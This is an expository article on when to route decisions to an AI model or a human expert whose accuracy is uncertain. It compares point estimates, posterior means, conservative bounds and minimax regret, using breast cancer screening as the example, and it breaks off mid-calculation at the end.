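# Routing Decisions Between Humans and AI When Expert Accuracy Is Uncertain

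## The routing decision and the accuracy estimates it needs

Some organisations split a stream of decisions between an AI model and human experts. For example, a hospital lets software report some of its scans and sends the rest to radiologists, or an online platform lets a classifier handle most suspected hate speech and passes a small share to moderators. The router is the component that decides whether the AI or an expert handles each case, and it may be a trained model or a one-line rule. Deferral means sending a case to a human expert. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains routers on records of AI and expert decisions. Its papers usually call the router a "rejector", a term from older work on classifiers that could decline to answer.

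A router needs estimates of how often the AI and the expert are right. Measuring the AI's accuracy is fairly cheap, because it can be run on a few thousand cases with known answers. Expert time costs much more, so the expert's record is often short, old, or drawn from a different mix of cases. People who agree on the data can still route cases differently, depending on how they choose to treat the resulting uncertainty.

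### A mammogram with two possible readers

In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and around 97% of the exams are normal. In September 2026 Vara, a Berlin company whose software runs in more than half of Germany's organised screening programme, announced the first European certification for an AI that reports a mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. The AI may do this only for exams it classifies as clearly normal. MedTech Dive reported that every other exam goes to at least one radiologist. A monitoring system tracks cancer detection, recall (how many women are called back for more tests) and hardware changes at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when those signals move outside set limits. The radiologists are therefore the default, the party that handles a case when the evidence does not settle who is better.

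The AI does not have to be the better reader overall for this to make sense. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, compared the two on German screening data (Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers). At two sites that had contributed nothing to training, the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers and the average radiologist 87.2%. The AI also correctly cleared fewer of the normal exams, 91.3% against 93.4%. But when the team simulated a split, with the AI's confident verdicts standing and the radiologist deciding the rest, the combination found 2.6 points more cancers than the radiologist and cleared 1.0 point more of the normal exams. (All the cancers were ones that screening had caught, so none of these figures counts cancers that slipped past screening altogether.)

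For routing, accuracy therefore has to mean the probability that the expert or the AI is right on a given kind of case, rather than average accuracy across all cases.

Narrowing the question to one kind of case leaves much less evidence. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch test of a similar split on 41,469 past exams, half used to set the thresholds and half for testing. The AI alone decided the 38% of exams where it was certain, and overall detection and recall rates were about the same as with two radiologists reading every exam. On the exams it decided, the AI found 85.4% of the cancers, against 88.9% for double reading. Those exams had a cancer rate of 9.8 per 1,000, so the comparison rests on fewer than 80 cancers, and the 3.5-point difference amounts to about three women.

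Bigger studies help only if they measure the accuracy that the routing decision depends on. Vara's own study of more than 460,000 women compared standard double reading with AI-supported double reading, which detected more cancers. That result does not show how the AI alone compares with a radiologist on the exams it may now report without one.

### The ideal rule

Suppose for a moment that the router knew both accuracies exactly. It should then defer when the expert's accuracy on this kind of case exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of deferral. Write $a_E(x)$ for the probability that the expert is right on a case with features $x$, $a_M(x)$ for the same probability for the AI model, and $c$ for the cost of deferring. The ideal rule is

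$$\text{defer if } a_E(x) - a_M(x) > c, \text{ and otherwise let the AI decide.}$$

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that no other rule has a lower expected loss, where the loss counts one for each wrong answer and $c$ for each deferral. Their paper is about cascades, in which one AI model passes some inputs to another that uses more compute, but the loss they minimise is a special case of the one used for human experts. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, had already derived the rule for human experts with $c = 0$.

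The unit of $c$ is one wrong answer. If an error does €1,000 of damage and an expert reading costs €20, then $c$ is 0.02, and the expert has to be more than two percentage points more accurate than the AI to be worth asking. A limit on deferrals can also determine $c$. Jitkrittum and colleagues start from a cap on the share of cases that the system may defer, and under mild conditions each cap corresponds to some value of $c$. This means $c$ can apply to a clinic with two salaried radiologists and a long queue, even if it pays no fee per reading. The simple version treats all errors as equally bad, but the losses can be weighted when errors differ in severity, as a missed cancer and a false alarm do.

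Mozannar and Sontag also allow the expert to have information that the AI lacks, such as a patient's history. The router still sees only $x$, so $a_E(x)$ is an average over all the patients who look the same to the AI, including some for whom the extra information is decisive and others for whom it is useless.

A common shortcut ignores the expert's accuracy and defers whenever the AI's confidence is low. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this with the ideal rule, under which the system answers even a hard case itself if it doesn't expect the expert to do better. Jitkrittum and colleagues give examples where the shortcut fails. In one, the second reader is a specialist who is almost always right on some classes and no better than chance on the others. In another, some inputs have labels so unreliable that both readers score at chance. The shortcut defers all of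 these cases when the AI's confidence is low, including many where the second reader can't help. It works when the expert is equally accurate on every case, because the AI's accuracy alone then determines the order in which cases should go to the expert. Even then, the right cutoff is $a_E - c$, so setting it requires an estimate of the expert's accuracy.

### What a wrong routing decision costs

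Real routers work from estimates and will sometimes break the ideal rule. Regret is the loss from a routing decision compared with the best decision open to someone who knew the true accuracies. When the router goes against the rule on a case of kind $x$, the regret is

$$|a_E(x) - a_M(x) - c|,$$

and when it follows the rule the regret is zero. The excess-risk result of Jitkrittum and colleagues is this quantity averaged over all the cases that arrive.

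The formula is easy to check by counting errors. Suppose the expert is right on 85% of a certain kind of scan, the AI is right on 80%, and deferring to the expert carries no penalty. If the router wrongly keeps 100 of these scans with the AI, the AI will make 20 errors on average, where the expert would have made 15. The 100 routing mistakes therefore add five errors on average, and the other 15 would be expected even with correct routing.

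This makes near-ties fairly harmless. If the expert's true accuracy is 79%, deferring to that expert by mistake costs one extra error per hundred cases. Near-ties are also where the data are least able to tell the two readers apart: halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of test cases needed to detect it, while the loss per misrouted case only halves. The bad situation is a big gap behind a short record. (A small gap can still add up in a big programme. One percentage point on 250,000 decisions a month, roughly the number of screenings that pass through Vara's software in Germany, would be 2,500 errors.)

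### Too much deferral and too little

Over-deferral means sending cases to the expert that the AI would have handled better, after accounting for the cost of deferral. Under-deferral means leaving cases to the AI that the expert would have handled better, even after accounting for that cost. Both are judged by the true accuracies of the expert and the AI on that kind of case, not by which of them was right on a particular one.

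Take an expert who is right on 90% of some kind of case and an AI that is right on 80%. Assume free deferral and errors that are independent of each other. The router defers 100 of these cases, and on average they break down like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 72 | 18 |
| Expert wrong | 8 | 2 |

In eight of the hundred cases the router sent to the expert, the AI had the right answer and the expert overruled it with a wrong one. These eight do not count as over-deferral, because the router could not distinguish them from the other 92 when it made the decision, and keeping all hundred with the AI would have produced ten more errors. Keeping them would have been under-deferral in every case, including those eight, where the AI was right.

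Jitkrittum and colleagues call the rule that judges by outcomes the "one-hot oracle". When deferral has a cost, it defers only the cases that the AI gets wrong and the expert gets right. In the table, it would defer 18 cases and get 98 of the 100 right, against 90 for the ideal rule. Nobody can run it, because it needs the correct answers in advance. It is useful as an upper bound, but even a router given the exact accuracies of both the AI and the expert would fall eight points short of it.

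*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in terms of causal inference. The effect of deferring one case is +1 if only the expert gets it right, −1 if only the AI does, and 0 otherwise. A router has to act on the average of this effect over similar cases. That average is hard to learn from ordinary operation because the system records the human's answer only for the cases it deferred. This is an example of selective feedback, which means learning whether a decision was right only for cases that went a certain way. If the AI's answer is also available for the deferred cases, the two can be compared there directly. If it is not, Palomba and colleagues can estimate the effect only near the cutoff, by comparing cases that narrowly went to the human with cases that narrowly did not. Either way, no one finds out what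 the expert would have said about the cases left to the AI, so the records provide evidence of over-deferral but little evidence of under-deferral.

### Seventeen out of twenty

Now suppose the expert's accuracy is uncertain. An AI is right on 80% of scans of a certain kind, a figure based on so many cases that it is effectively exact. A radiologist has read 20 test scans of the same kind and got 17 right. If deferring carries no penalty, should the router defer to the radiologist?

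A point estimate is a single number that the router treats as the true accuracy. The obvious estimate is the share of test cases answered correctly, 17/20 = 0.85. This is above 0.80, so the router defers.

The posterior mean is the average of all possible accuracies, weighted by their probability after seeing the data. Calculating it requires a prior, which gives the probability of each accuracy before seeing the data. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior and $k$ right answers out of $n$, the posterior mean is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, as if the radiologist had read two more scans and got one of them right. For this radiologist it is 18/22, or 0.818. The router still defers, but only narrowly, and the posterior probability that the radiologist is less accurate than the AI is 37%. A deferral cost of 0.02 would raise the threshold to 0.82, which is above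 the posterior mean but below the point estimate. The choice of prior matters with so few cases. A uniform prior is rather pessimistic for a trained radiologist, and a prior equivalent to 20 earlier cases with 18 right would give 35/40, or 0.875.

A lower bound is a figure set low enough that the true accuracy exceeds it with a stated confidence, and an upper bound is set high enough that the true accuracy falls below it with a stated confidence. A standard way to get both is the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy reasonably consistent with the observed record. If the true accuracy is $p$, the share of right answers in 20 cases varies around $p$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/20}$. The 95% interval keeps each $p$ for which the observed 0.85 lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations. At $p = 0.64$ the standard deviation is 0.107, and 1.96 times that is 0.21, which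 is the distance from 0.64 to 0.85, so the lower bound is about 0.64. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.95.

The interval therefore runs from about 0.64 to 0.95, where "95%" means that intervals built this way contain the true accuracy in roughly 95 out of 100 repetitions. The lower bound of 0.64 is far below 0.80, and a router that insists on it leaves the scan with the AI. (A one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the low side, is a little higher at 0.68. The decision is the same.)

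The interval is wide because 17 out of 20 is weak evidence. A radiologist exactly as accurate as the AI would score 17 or more in 41% of such tests, and one with a true accuracy of 75% would do so in 23%.

How much testing would satisfy the cautious router? If the radiologist keeps scoring 85%, the lower bound passes 0.80 once the observed lead of 0.05 exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, calculated at $p = 0.80$:

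$$0.05 > 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{n}}, \quad \text{which gives } n > \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.16}{0.05^2} \approx 245.9.$$

So it takes about 246 test cases, more than twelve times as many as the radiologist has read.

| Test record | Point estimate | Posterior mean (uniform prior) | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.818 | 0.640 to 0.948 |
| 85 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.843 | 0.767 to 0.907 |
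| 170 of 200 | 0.85 | 0.847 | 0.794 to 0.893 |
| 221 of 260 | 0.85 | 0.847 | 0.802 to 0.888 |

Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on the radiologist's true accuracy, which nobody knows. If it is 85%, the cautious router gives up five correct answers per hundred scans while it waits, but if it is 70%, the routers that defer lose ten per hundred.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how much it matters whether a routing rule uses a point estimate or a lower confidence bound. Their system has no human experts. A cheap AI judge keeps the verdicts it is confident about and escalates the rest to GPT-6, which is more accurate and far more expensive. When about 100 labelled cases were used to choose the confidence threshold, the point estimate led to a risk of about 45% of losing more than two points of accuracy, and the lower bound cut that risk to about 5%. In a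 live test on two new kinds of task, the lower-bound rule matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of the cases. Li and colleagues required proof that the cheap judge's verdicts could stand, so doubt led to more escalation, whereas the radiologist example requires proof of the expert's accuracy, so doubt leads to less deferral.

### Four ways to treat the uncertainty

A router with a record like 17 out of 20 can do one of four things.

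- It can use the best single estimate, 0.85 or 0.818, as though it were the truth, much as *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) picks among experts by the raw share of past cases each got right, counting only the answers that the AI still finds plausible.
- It can require a conservative bound and leave cases with the default until the evidence clears the bar, an approach close to that of *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), where human experts are the fallback and the AI may take over only as far as a quality guarantee allows.
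- It can lean towards deferral in order to learn, sending the radiologist more scans than the present record justifies because each one adds to that record; *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies learning of this sort during deployment, although there the unknown is the accuracy of a language model and the expert supplies the feedback.
- Or it can act on the whole range of uncertainty, carrying every accuracy the radiologist might have into the decision with its probability attached, so that the size of each possible mistake counts as well as its likelihood, and further testing is one of the options.

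## The case for using the best single estimate

When a router sends a scan to a radiologist, the expected loss is the probability that the radiologist gets it wrong, plus the cost of deferral. If the radiologist's accuracy is uncertain, the router has to average over the accuracies still thought possible:

$$E[1 - a_E + c] = 1 - E[a_E] + c.$$

For a single routing decision, uncertainty about an expert's accuracy averages out, so only the mean matters. Suppose one radiologist is right on exactly 85% of scans of a given type, and another is equally likely to be right on 70% of them or on all of them. Each has an 85% chance of reading the next scan correctly. If deferral is free and the AI is right on 80%, the scan should go to the radiologist in both cases. The decision is the same whether the 85% estimate comes from 10 cases or 1,000.

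The mean already includes the risk that the radiologist is worse than the AI. For the radiologist who got 17 out of 20, a uniform prior puts that risk at 37%. Weighted by the size of the possible shortfall, it lowers the expected number of correct answers by about 2.5 per hundred deferred scans. The chance that the radiologist is better raises it by about 4.3. The net gain is 1.8, which is the gap between the posterior mean of 0.818 and the AI's 0.80. A router that also penalized the radiologist because their accuracy is uncertain would count the 2.5 twice.

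Minimising regret leads to the same decision as minimising errors. Lim and Park (2026) explain why in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. Average regret is the average payoff of someone who knows the truth minus the average payoff of the router's rule, and the first payoff is the same whatever rule the router uses.

### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that losses are linear, meaning that ten errors are ten times as bad as one. This hardly matters for a single scan, because the reading is either right or wrong and both radiologists have the same chance of being right. Even a very risk-averse hospital has no reason to prefer one of them. Over a hundred scans they differ, because the first will get about 85 right and the second either about 70 or all 100. Adding up the errors still seems reasonable if each one harms a different patient, but not if, for example,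 30 errors in a month would close the clinic. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) studies squared regret, which penalises large shortfalls more than proportionally. Under that measure, the best rule is to divide the cases between the options instead of giving them all to the apparent winner.

This argument also assumes that nobody learns anything from the decision. If the radiologist's answers feed back into the estimate, there is an extra reason to choose an expert with a short record, who might turn out to be much better than the AI. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) analyses a decision-maker who can either settle after a first sample or pay for a second. The best rule is to collect the second sample if the observed lead, divided by its standard error, lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, and otherwise to settle. In this model, the chance to learn affects the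 timing of the decision, but the decision-maker still chooses whichever option is ahead on the data so far, however small its lead after the second sample.

The argument also considers a single expert in isolation, but a router that picks the expert with the best record out of twenty will tend to pick someone whose score is partly due to luck.

The assumption that causes the most trouble in practice is the prior.

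### Three out of three

Suppose an expert has answered three test cases, all correctly, and the AI is right on 90% of cases like these. The expert's raw success rate is 1.00, so the router sends the case to the expert. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 4/5 (0.80), so the router keeps the case with the AI. With the prior from the earlier example, equivalent to 20 previous cases with 18 right, the posterior mean is 21/23 (0.913), so the router sends the case to the expert.

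The linearity argument supports using the posterior mean, not the raw rate, although people often use the two interchangeably. An expert with a true accuracy of 70% gets three out of three right about a third of the time, so the raw rate of 1.00 is hard to believe as an expected accuracy. Under the uniform prior, the expert would need nine correct answers in a row to overtake this AI.

The difference shrinks as records get longer, so the prior matters most when the record is short, which is also when routing most needs guidance.

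The records of other experts are a respectable source for a prior. If a hospital has test results for forty radiologists, their spread shows which accuracies are common, and the router can move each radiologist's estimate towards the group average, further for those with shorter records. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews several results from public policy research that support this method, which statisticians call shrinkage. In one, on cash transfers to poor households, a planner who treats noisy estimates of need as the truth is using an inadmissible rule, meaning that some other rule never does worse and sometimes does better. That problem involves many estimates at once, as the hospital's does, but a clinic with two radiologists has no such group to draw on.

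Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, doubts that decision-makers usually have a credible prior and notes that Bayesians don't agree on a default one. He proposes judging decision rules without a prior.

### Judging the rule before the data arrive

The framework comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician who developed it between 1939 and 1950. Wald's idea was to evaluate a whole rule before seeing any data. A rule assigns an action to every record that could turn up, for example "defer if the radiologist gets 17 or more of the 20 test scans right". A state of nature is one possible version of the truth, which in routing means one pair of accuracies for the expert and the AI. In any given state the test will sometimes produce a misleading record, and the rule will then pick the wrong party. With free deferral, its expected regret in that state is

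$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \times |a_E - a_M|.$$

This is the regret of a single routing decision, averaged over all the test records that could have come up.

A rule that does well in one state may do badly in another, so the decision-maker needs a way to compare rules across states. Averaging over the states with a prior leads back to the posterior mean. Maximin instead picks the rule with the best worst-case accuracy. If the AI is right on 80% of cases, a rule that never defers to the expert guarantees 80%, and any rule that defers after some track records will score below 80% for some expert who is worse than the AI. Maximin would therefore leave every case with the AI even after the expert had answered a thousand in a row correctly, which is absurd. The statistician Leonard Savage made this complaint about maximin in 1951, calling it "ultrapessimistic".

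Manski prefers minimax regret, which picks the rule whose largest expected regret over all possible states is smallest. By this criterion, never deferring no longer looks safe, because its regret reaches 0.20 if the expert never makes a mistake.

The empirical success rule uses the raw point estimates directly, choosing whichever option had the higher success rate in the data. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2025) credits Karl Schlag and Jörg Stoye with proving that this rule, with ties broken at random, minimises maximum regret when each outcome is a success or a failure and both options have equally large samples. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) proves a version of this result for normally distributed estimates.

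The proof is easiest to follow as a game against an opponent who sets the true accuracies to cause as much regret as possible. The opponent's best plan is to toss a fair coin to decide whether the expert or the AI is more accurate, with the same gap either way. The router can then do no better than choose whichever did better in the test. If the router does this, the opponent gains nothing by favouring either side. Neither can improve, so no other rule has a lower maximum regret.

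The coin toss is itself a prior, and under that prior the winner of the test has the higher posterior mean. So the argument without priors also rests on comparing posterior means, as the linearity argument does, but with the prior that makes the decision hardest instead of the most believable one.

### Empirical success against a hypothesis test

Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov compared this rule with standard medical practice, in which a new treatment replaces the existing one only after a statistically significant result. They considered a trial with 145 subjects on each of two treatments and a success-or-failure outcome. The first rule was to pick the treatment with more successes. The second was to adopt the new treatment only if a one-sided z-test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that it was no better. They assumed nothing about the true success rates and computed each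 rule's regret over a fine grid of possible pairs of rates.

The maximum regret was 0.01 for empirical success and 0.05 for the z-test, or one and five lost successes per hundred patients. For both rules, regret is low when the treatments are nearly equal, because a mistake then loses few successes, and when they are far apart, because mistakes are then rare. It peaks in between. For empirical success, Manski puts the peak at a difference of about 3 percentage points in either direction, where the rule picks the wrong treatment about 35% of the time. (A normal approximation puts it nearer 4.4 points, with an error rate of 23%. Regret is nearly flat in this range, so the maximum is still 0.01.) For the z-test, regret peaks when the new treatment is about 8 points better. The observed lead then usually falls short of significance, so the test keeps the inferior treatment about 60% of the time.

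Maximum regret is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the z-test would need about 25 times as many subjects, or about 3,600 on each treatment, to bring its maximum regret down to 0.01. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, reports that empirical success came much closer to optimal than common tests did at every sample size and design examined, not only with samples of 145.

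The test does badly because it controls the probability of one kind of error and ignores how much harm each error does. Manski illustrates this with a cancer that patients survive for one year on average under the standard treatment. A new treatment gives them either four months or five years. A conventional trial design accepts a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The expected loss is then about 0.03 years if the new treatment is worse and 0.8 years if it is better. Swapping the two error rates would cut the maximum expected loss from 0.8 years to 0.2. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) repeats the objection and adds that nothing in the theory of testing justifies the 5% and 20% conventions.

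Someone could still defend the test by arguing that adopting a bad treatment is worse than missing a good one. Opocher describes a calculation by Tetenov in which a 5% test is the best choice only if the decision-maker weighs the regret from wrongly adopting the new treatment about 102 times as heavily as the regret from wrongly rejecting it.

### From treatments to readers

In routing, the human expert corresponds to the existing treatment and the AI to the new one. Suppose each answers 145 test cases. A hospital that lets the AI take over only after a statistically significant result could lose up to five correct answers per hundred cases, while one that chooses whichever scored higher could lose at most about one.

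The comparison with a trial is inexact because each patient in a trial gets one treatment, while an AI and a radiologist can read the same scans. If both tend to misread the same scans, the test measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than it would with two independent groups of scans, which helps the router.

The sample sizes are a bigger problem. In medicine the existing treatment is usually the one with the long record, but in routing it is usually the AI. If the AI's accuracy is effectively exact, only the expert's record is uncertain, and the minimax-regret rule becomes a threshold on the number of correct answers, as Opocher notes for trials where the existing treatment's success rate is known. The radiologist with 20 test scans, set against an AI that is right on 80%, fits this case. The binomial distribution gives the maximum regret of each rule:

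| Rule | Defers after | Maximum regret | Radiologist's accuracy in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate above 0.80 | 17 or more right | 0.018 | about 86% |
| 95% Wilson lower bound above 0.80 | 20 right | 0.100 | about 93% |
| Never defer | no record | 0.200 | 100% |

With a uniform prior, the posterior mean also first exceeds 0.80 at 17 correct answers, so it gives the same rule as the raw rate. The lower bound requires a perfect score, and a radiologist who is right on 93% of scans, 13 points better than the AI, would fall short of that more than three-quarters of the time. The lower bound almost eliminates the risk of deferring to a radiologist who is worse than the AI, but under the raw rate that risk reduces the number of correct answers by at most about 1.2 per hundred scans on average.

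The choice is harder when the expert has got three out of three right. If the AI is right on 90% of cases, deferring to the expert after a perfect score has a maximum regret of about 0.07, reached when the expert's true accuracy is about 68%. Never deferring has a maximum regret of 0.10, so minimax regret favours deferring, while the posterior mean under a uniform prior favours the AI. Neither answer is a mistake. They differ because a uniform prior gives a lot of weight to mediocre experts, while minimax regret judges each rule by the expert accuracy at which its regret is largest.

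Nobody has a general formula for the minimax-regret rule when both accuracies are uncertain and the samples are unequal, but Guggenberger and Huang approximated it by computer. With 10 cases for one option and 110 for the other, empirical success had a maximum regret of 0.035, against 0.028 for the near-optimal rule. With 100 and 200 cases, the two were nearly equal, at 0.0109 and 0.0104. Empirical success therefore performs somewhat worse than the near-optimal rule when one record is very short, though the loss is much smaller than the z-test's in the balanced trial. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015) gives a bound on the maximum regret of empirical success that grows with $\sqrt{1/n_E + 1/n_M}$, where $n_E$ and $n_M$ are the numbers of test cases for the expert and the AI. Once $n_M$ is large, testing the AI on more cases does little to lower the bound, because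 nearly all of it comes from the expert's short record.

Minimax regret can also give bad advice when the samples are very unequal. Lim and Park discuss Stoye's example, in which one option succeeded in 550 of 1,000 cases and the other in 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule for trials that assign each subject by coin toss compares the number of successes above half, which is 50 for the first option and 49 for the second. It therefore picks the option with a 55% success rate over the one with 99%. Coin tosses would practically never produce such a lopsided split, so this choice has practically no effect on the rule's guarantee. But someone who has these data has good reason to ignore the rule, because the guarantee covers its average performance over all the data sets that could have occurred, and the rule may still do badly on the one that did.

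The last difficulty is that one success rate for the whole population can be enough for a trial, while a router needs accuracies for each kind of case. Opocher describes a result of Stoye's for features that vary continuously, such as a patient's exact age. If accuracy could change arbitrarily from one value to the next, past cases would provide no guaranteed information about the next one, and a decision-maker following the minimax-regret rule would ignore the data. To make use of the data, the decision-maker has to assume that similar cases have similar accuracies. That assumption is much easier to defend than a full prior, but the argument without priors still depends on some prior knowledge.

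### What a trained router compares

Most work on learning to defer adopts the best-single-estimate position without arguing for it. The training loss of Mozannar and Sontag shows how. Each training example contains the features of a case, the correct label $y$ and the expert's answer $m$. The model produces a score for every possible label and one extra score for deferral, then converts them all into positive shares that add up to one. Write $s_y$ for the share on the correct label and $s_\perp$ for the share on deferral. The loss on one example is

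$$-\log s_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log s_\perp,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[m = y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Every example pushes up the share of its correct label, and those that the expert got right push up the share of deferral as well. The router defers when deferral has the largest share.

Suppose the training data contain 20 scans with identical features, of which 16 are normal and 4 show cancer, and the expert read 17 of them correctly. The total loss on these scans is

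$$-16\log s_{\text{normal}} - 4\log s_{\text{cancer}} - 17\log s_\perp.$$

The training loss is smallest when the shares are proportional to the counts, at 16/37, 4/37 and 17/37. The router defers because 17 is more than 16, which amounts to comparing the expert's raw success rate of 17/20 with the 16/20 that the AI would get by always answering "normal". The shares would be identical for 2,000 such scans with the same proportions, so they don't reflect how much evidence supports the expert's score.

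A real network shares parameters between similar cases instead of treating each kind of scan separately. This smooths the estimates somewhat, as shrinkage does, but no term in the loss accounts for how few cases the expert has answered. Mozannar and Sontag offer a parameter, $\alpha$, that makes deferral more or less attractive by changing the weight on the label for examples the expert got right. But $\alpha$ is a single tuned setting for the whole model, so it applies equally to an expert with 20 cases and one with 2,000.

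Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent, meaning that the classifier and router that minimise its true average follow the ideal rule for free deferral. Knowing that average would take unlimited data, and routers trained on finite data can be miscalibrated, so their scores may not match anyone's real accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag also derive a bound for finite samples, but it concerns the average loss over all cases, so a router could satisfy it and still do badly on a rare kind of scan. Manski objects to defending plug-in decisions by what happens as the sample grows without limit, because the decision-maker has to choose with the sample at hand, which is 20 scans in the radiologist example.

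## The case for requiring a conservative bound

A radiologist who reads 17 of 20 test scans correctly has a measured accuracy of 85%, but 20 scans are weak evidence that she is more accurate than an AI that is right on 80%. Someone who relies on the best single estimate would still defer to her. Supporters of a conservative bound would move a case away from the default only when the evidence shows, with a stated confidence, that the other party is good enough.

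*Knightian Decision Theory*, by the economist Truman Bewley, formalizes this position. Standard theories of choice assume that a person can rank any two options. Bewley dropped that assumption because someone who can't settle on one set of probabilities may have no basis for ranking some pairs. He replaced it with an "inertia assumption", which holds that people accept an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. In routing, the status quo is the default, and another party gets the case only if there is enough evidence to rank it above the default.

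### What the guarantee covers

The main argument for the bound is that the router will rarely do worse than the default. Suppose the AI is the default and is right on exactly 80% of cases, and the router sends a case to the expert only when a 95% lower bound on the expert's accuracy exceeds 0.80. If the expert is no better than the AI, the bound will exceed 0.80 by chance in at most 5% of tests. In the rest, the router leaves the case with the AI and so matches the default. This guarantee holds whatever the expert's true accuracy is and requires no prior. It suits an organisation that has run a process for years and would be held responsible for making it worse.

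The 5% is the chance that an expert who is no better than the AI passes the test, not the share of passes that are mistakes. If a hospital runs the test on 100 kinds of scan and the AI is better on all of them, up to five kinds will pass on average, and all of those passes will be mistakes.

The guarantee also limits how often the router does worse than the default, but not how much worse it does. It also doesn't limit errors in which cases that should have gone to the expert stay with the AI. Errors of this kind caused the significance test's largest losses in Manski's comparison.

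### Comparing worst cases

Another argument comes from the theory of ambiguity, which deals with people who can't put a single probability on each possibility. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), describe such a person by a set of priors. The person finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set and picks the option for which it is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences, and in their theory the preferences also determine the set.

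A router has no preferences to start from, but it can use all the accuracies in a confidence interval as its set of possibilities. The expected number of correct answers is then lowest at the interval's lower bound, so the maxmin rule sends the case to whichever of the human and the AI has the higher lower bound.

This is less extreme than Wald's maximin, which considers every accuracy from 0 to 1, because a set of priors can exclude some of them. After a thousand correct answers in a row, the expert's 95% Wilson lower bound is 0.996, and the case goes to the expert.

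The objection to maxmin is that it ignores how much accuracy the safer choice gives up. The interval for the radiologist with 17 out of 20 correct runs from 0.640 to 0.948. Suppose the AI is much weaker than before, with a very long record showing that it is right on 66% of these scans. Maxmin keeps the scans with the AI because 0.66 is higher than 0.64. This choice gains two correct answers per hundred scans if the radiologist's true accuracy is at the bottom of the interval, but loses about 29 if it is at the top. With a uniform prior on the radiologist's accuracy, the expected loss is about 16 correct answers per hundred scans, and the probability that the radiologist is worse than this AI is about 4%.

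The maxmin decision depends on the confidence level used to construct the set, and the maxmin rule does not determine that level. A defender of maxmin could argue that the set was too wide and use an 80% interval instead. Its lower bound is 0.72, so the radiologist would then get the scans.

Routing by lower bounds also favours whichever party is cheaper to test, because a longer record raises the lower bound even if the success rate stays the same. That party is usually the AI, and among several experts it is the one who has worked the longest.

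### Conservative about whom?

People often describe a router as conservative without saying whose accuracy they are being conservative about. Take the same radiologist and an AI that also has a limited record, with 80 right out of 100 scans of this kind. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.711 to 0.867. Three rules could all claim to be cautious:

| Rule | Comparison | Who gets the scan |
|---|---|---|
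| Defer only if the radiologist's lower bound exceeds the AI's success rate | 0.640 against 0.80 | AI |
| Keep the scan with the AI only if its lower bound exceeds the radiologist's success rate | 0.711 against 0.85 | Radiologist |
| Leave the default only if the other party's lower bound exceeds the default's upper bound | 0.640 against 0.867, or 0.711 against 0.948 | Whoever is the default |

Using a lower bound on the expert's accuracy produces under-deferral. The radiologist's lower bound exceeds the AI's measured accuracy of 80% only after a perfect test score. If the radiologist's true accuracy is 85%, the router would therefore keep the scans with the AI after 96% of tests. If the router learns only from the cases it defers, it may never collect the evidence that would correct this.

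Using a lower bound for the AI's accuracy makes the router defer to the radiologist too often. With this record, the router gives the scans to the AI only if the radiologist gets 14 or fewer right on the test. A radiologist whose true accuracy is 75% would get 15 or more right in 62% of tests, and the router would then send scans to someone five percentage points less accurate than the AI's measured rate.

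With bounds on both human and AI accuracy, some cases can be settled only by the default, and the range of such cases is wide when records are short. Even if the AI's accuracy were known exactly, any value between 0.640 and 0.948 would leave the decision to the default. Two hospitals with identical data could therefore route every scan differently because one started with radiologists and the other with software.

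Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* leaves a similar gap. The theory identifies the options that no other option beats and that the person prefers to the status quo, but it does not predict which of them the person will choose. Bewley concedes that this may look like a defect, but suspects that the indeterminacy is real and important. For a router, it means that the test record can't justify the default, so someone has to justify it on other grounds.

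### A bound on the difference

Bounding the expert's accuracy and the AI's accuracy separately makes the band wider than necessary. The ideal rule depends only on the difference between the two accuracies, so it makes more sense to bound that difference.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI read the same 400 scans. The radiologist gets 352 right (88%) and the AI 328 (82%). The Wilson intervals are 0.844 to 0.908 for the radiologist and 0.779 to 0.855 for the AI. They overlap slightly, so a router that requires intervals that don't overlap leaves the scans with the default reader. But for the AI to be as good as the radiologist, the radiologist's true accuracy would have to be near the bottom of its interval and the AI's near the top of its own, which is much less likely than either one alone.

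The scans can also be counted jointly:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 308 | 44 |
| Radiologist wrong | 20 | 28 |

The 336 scans that both got right or both got wrong cancel out. The difference comes from the other 64, and is $(44-20)/400 = 0.06$. Its standard error is

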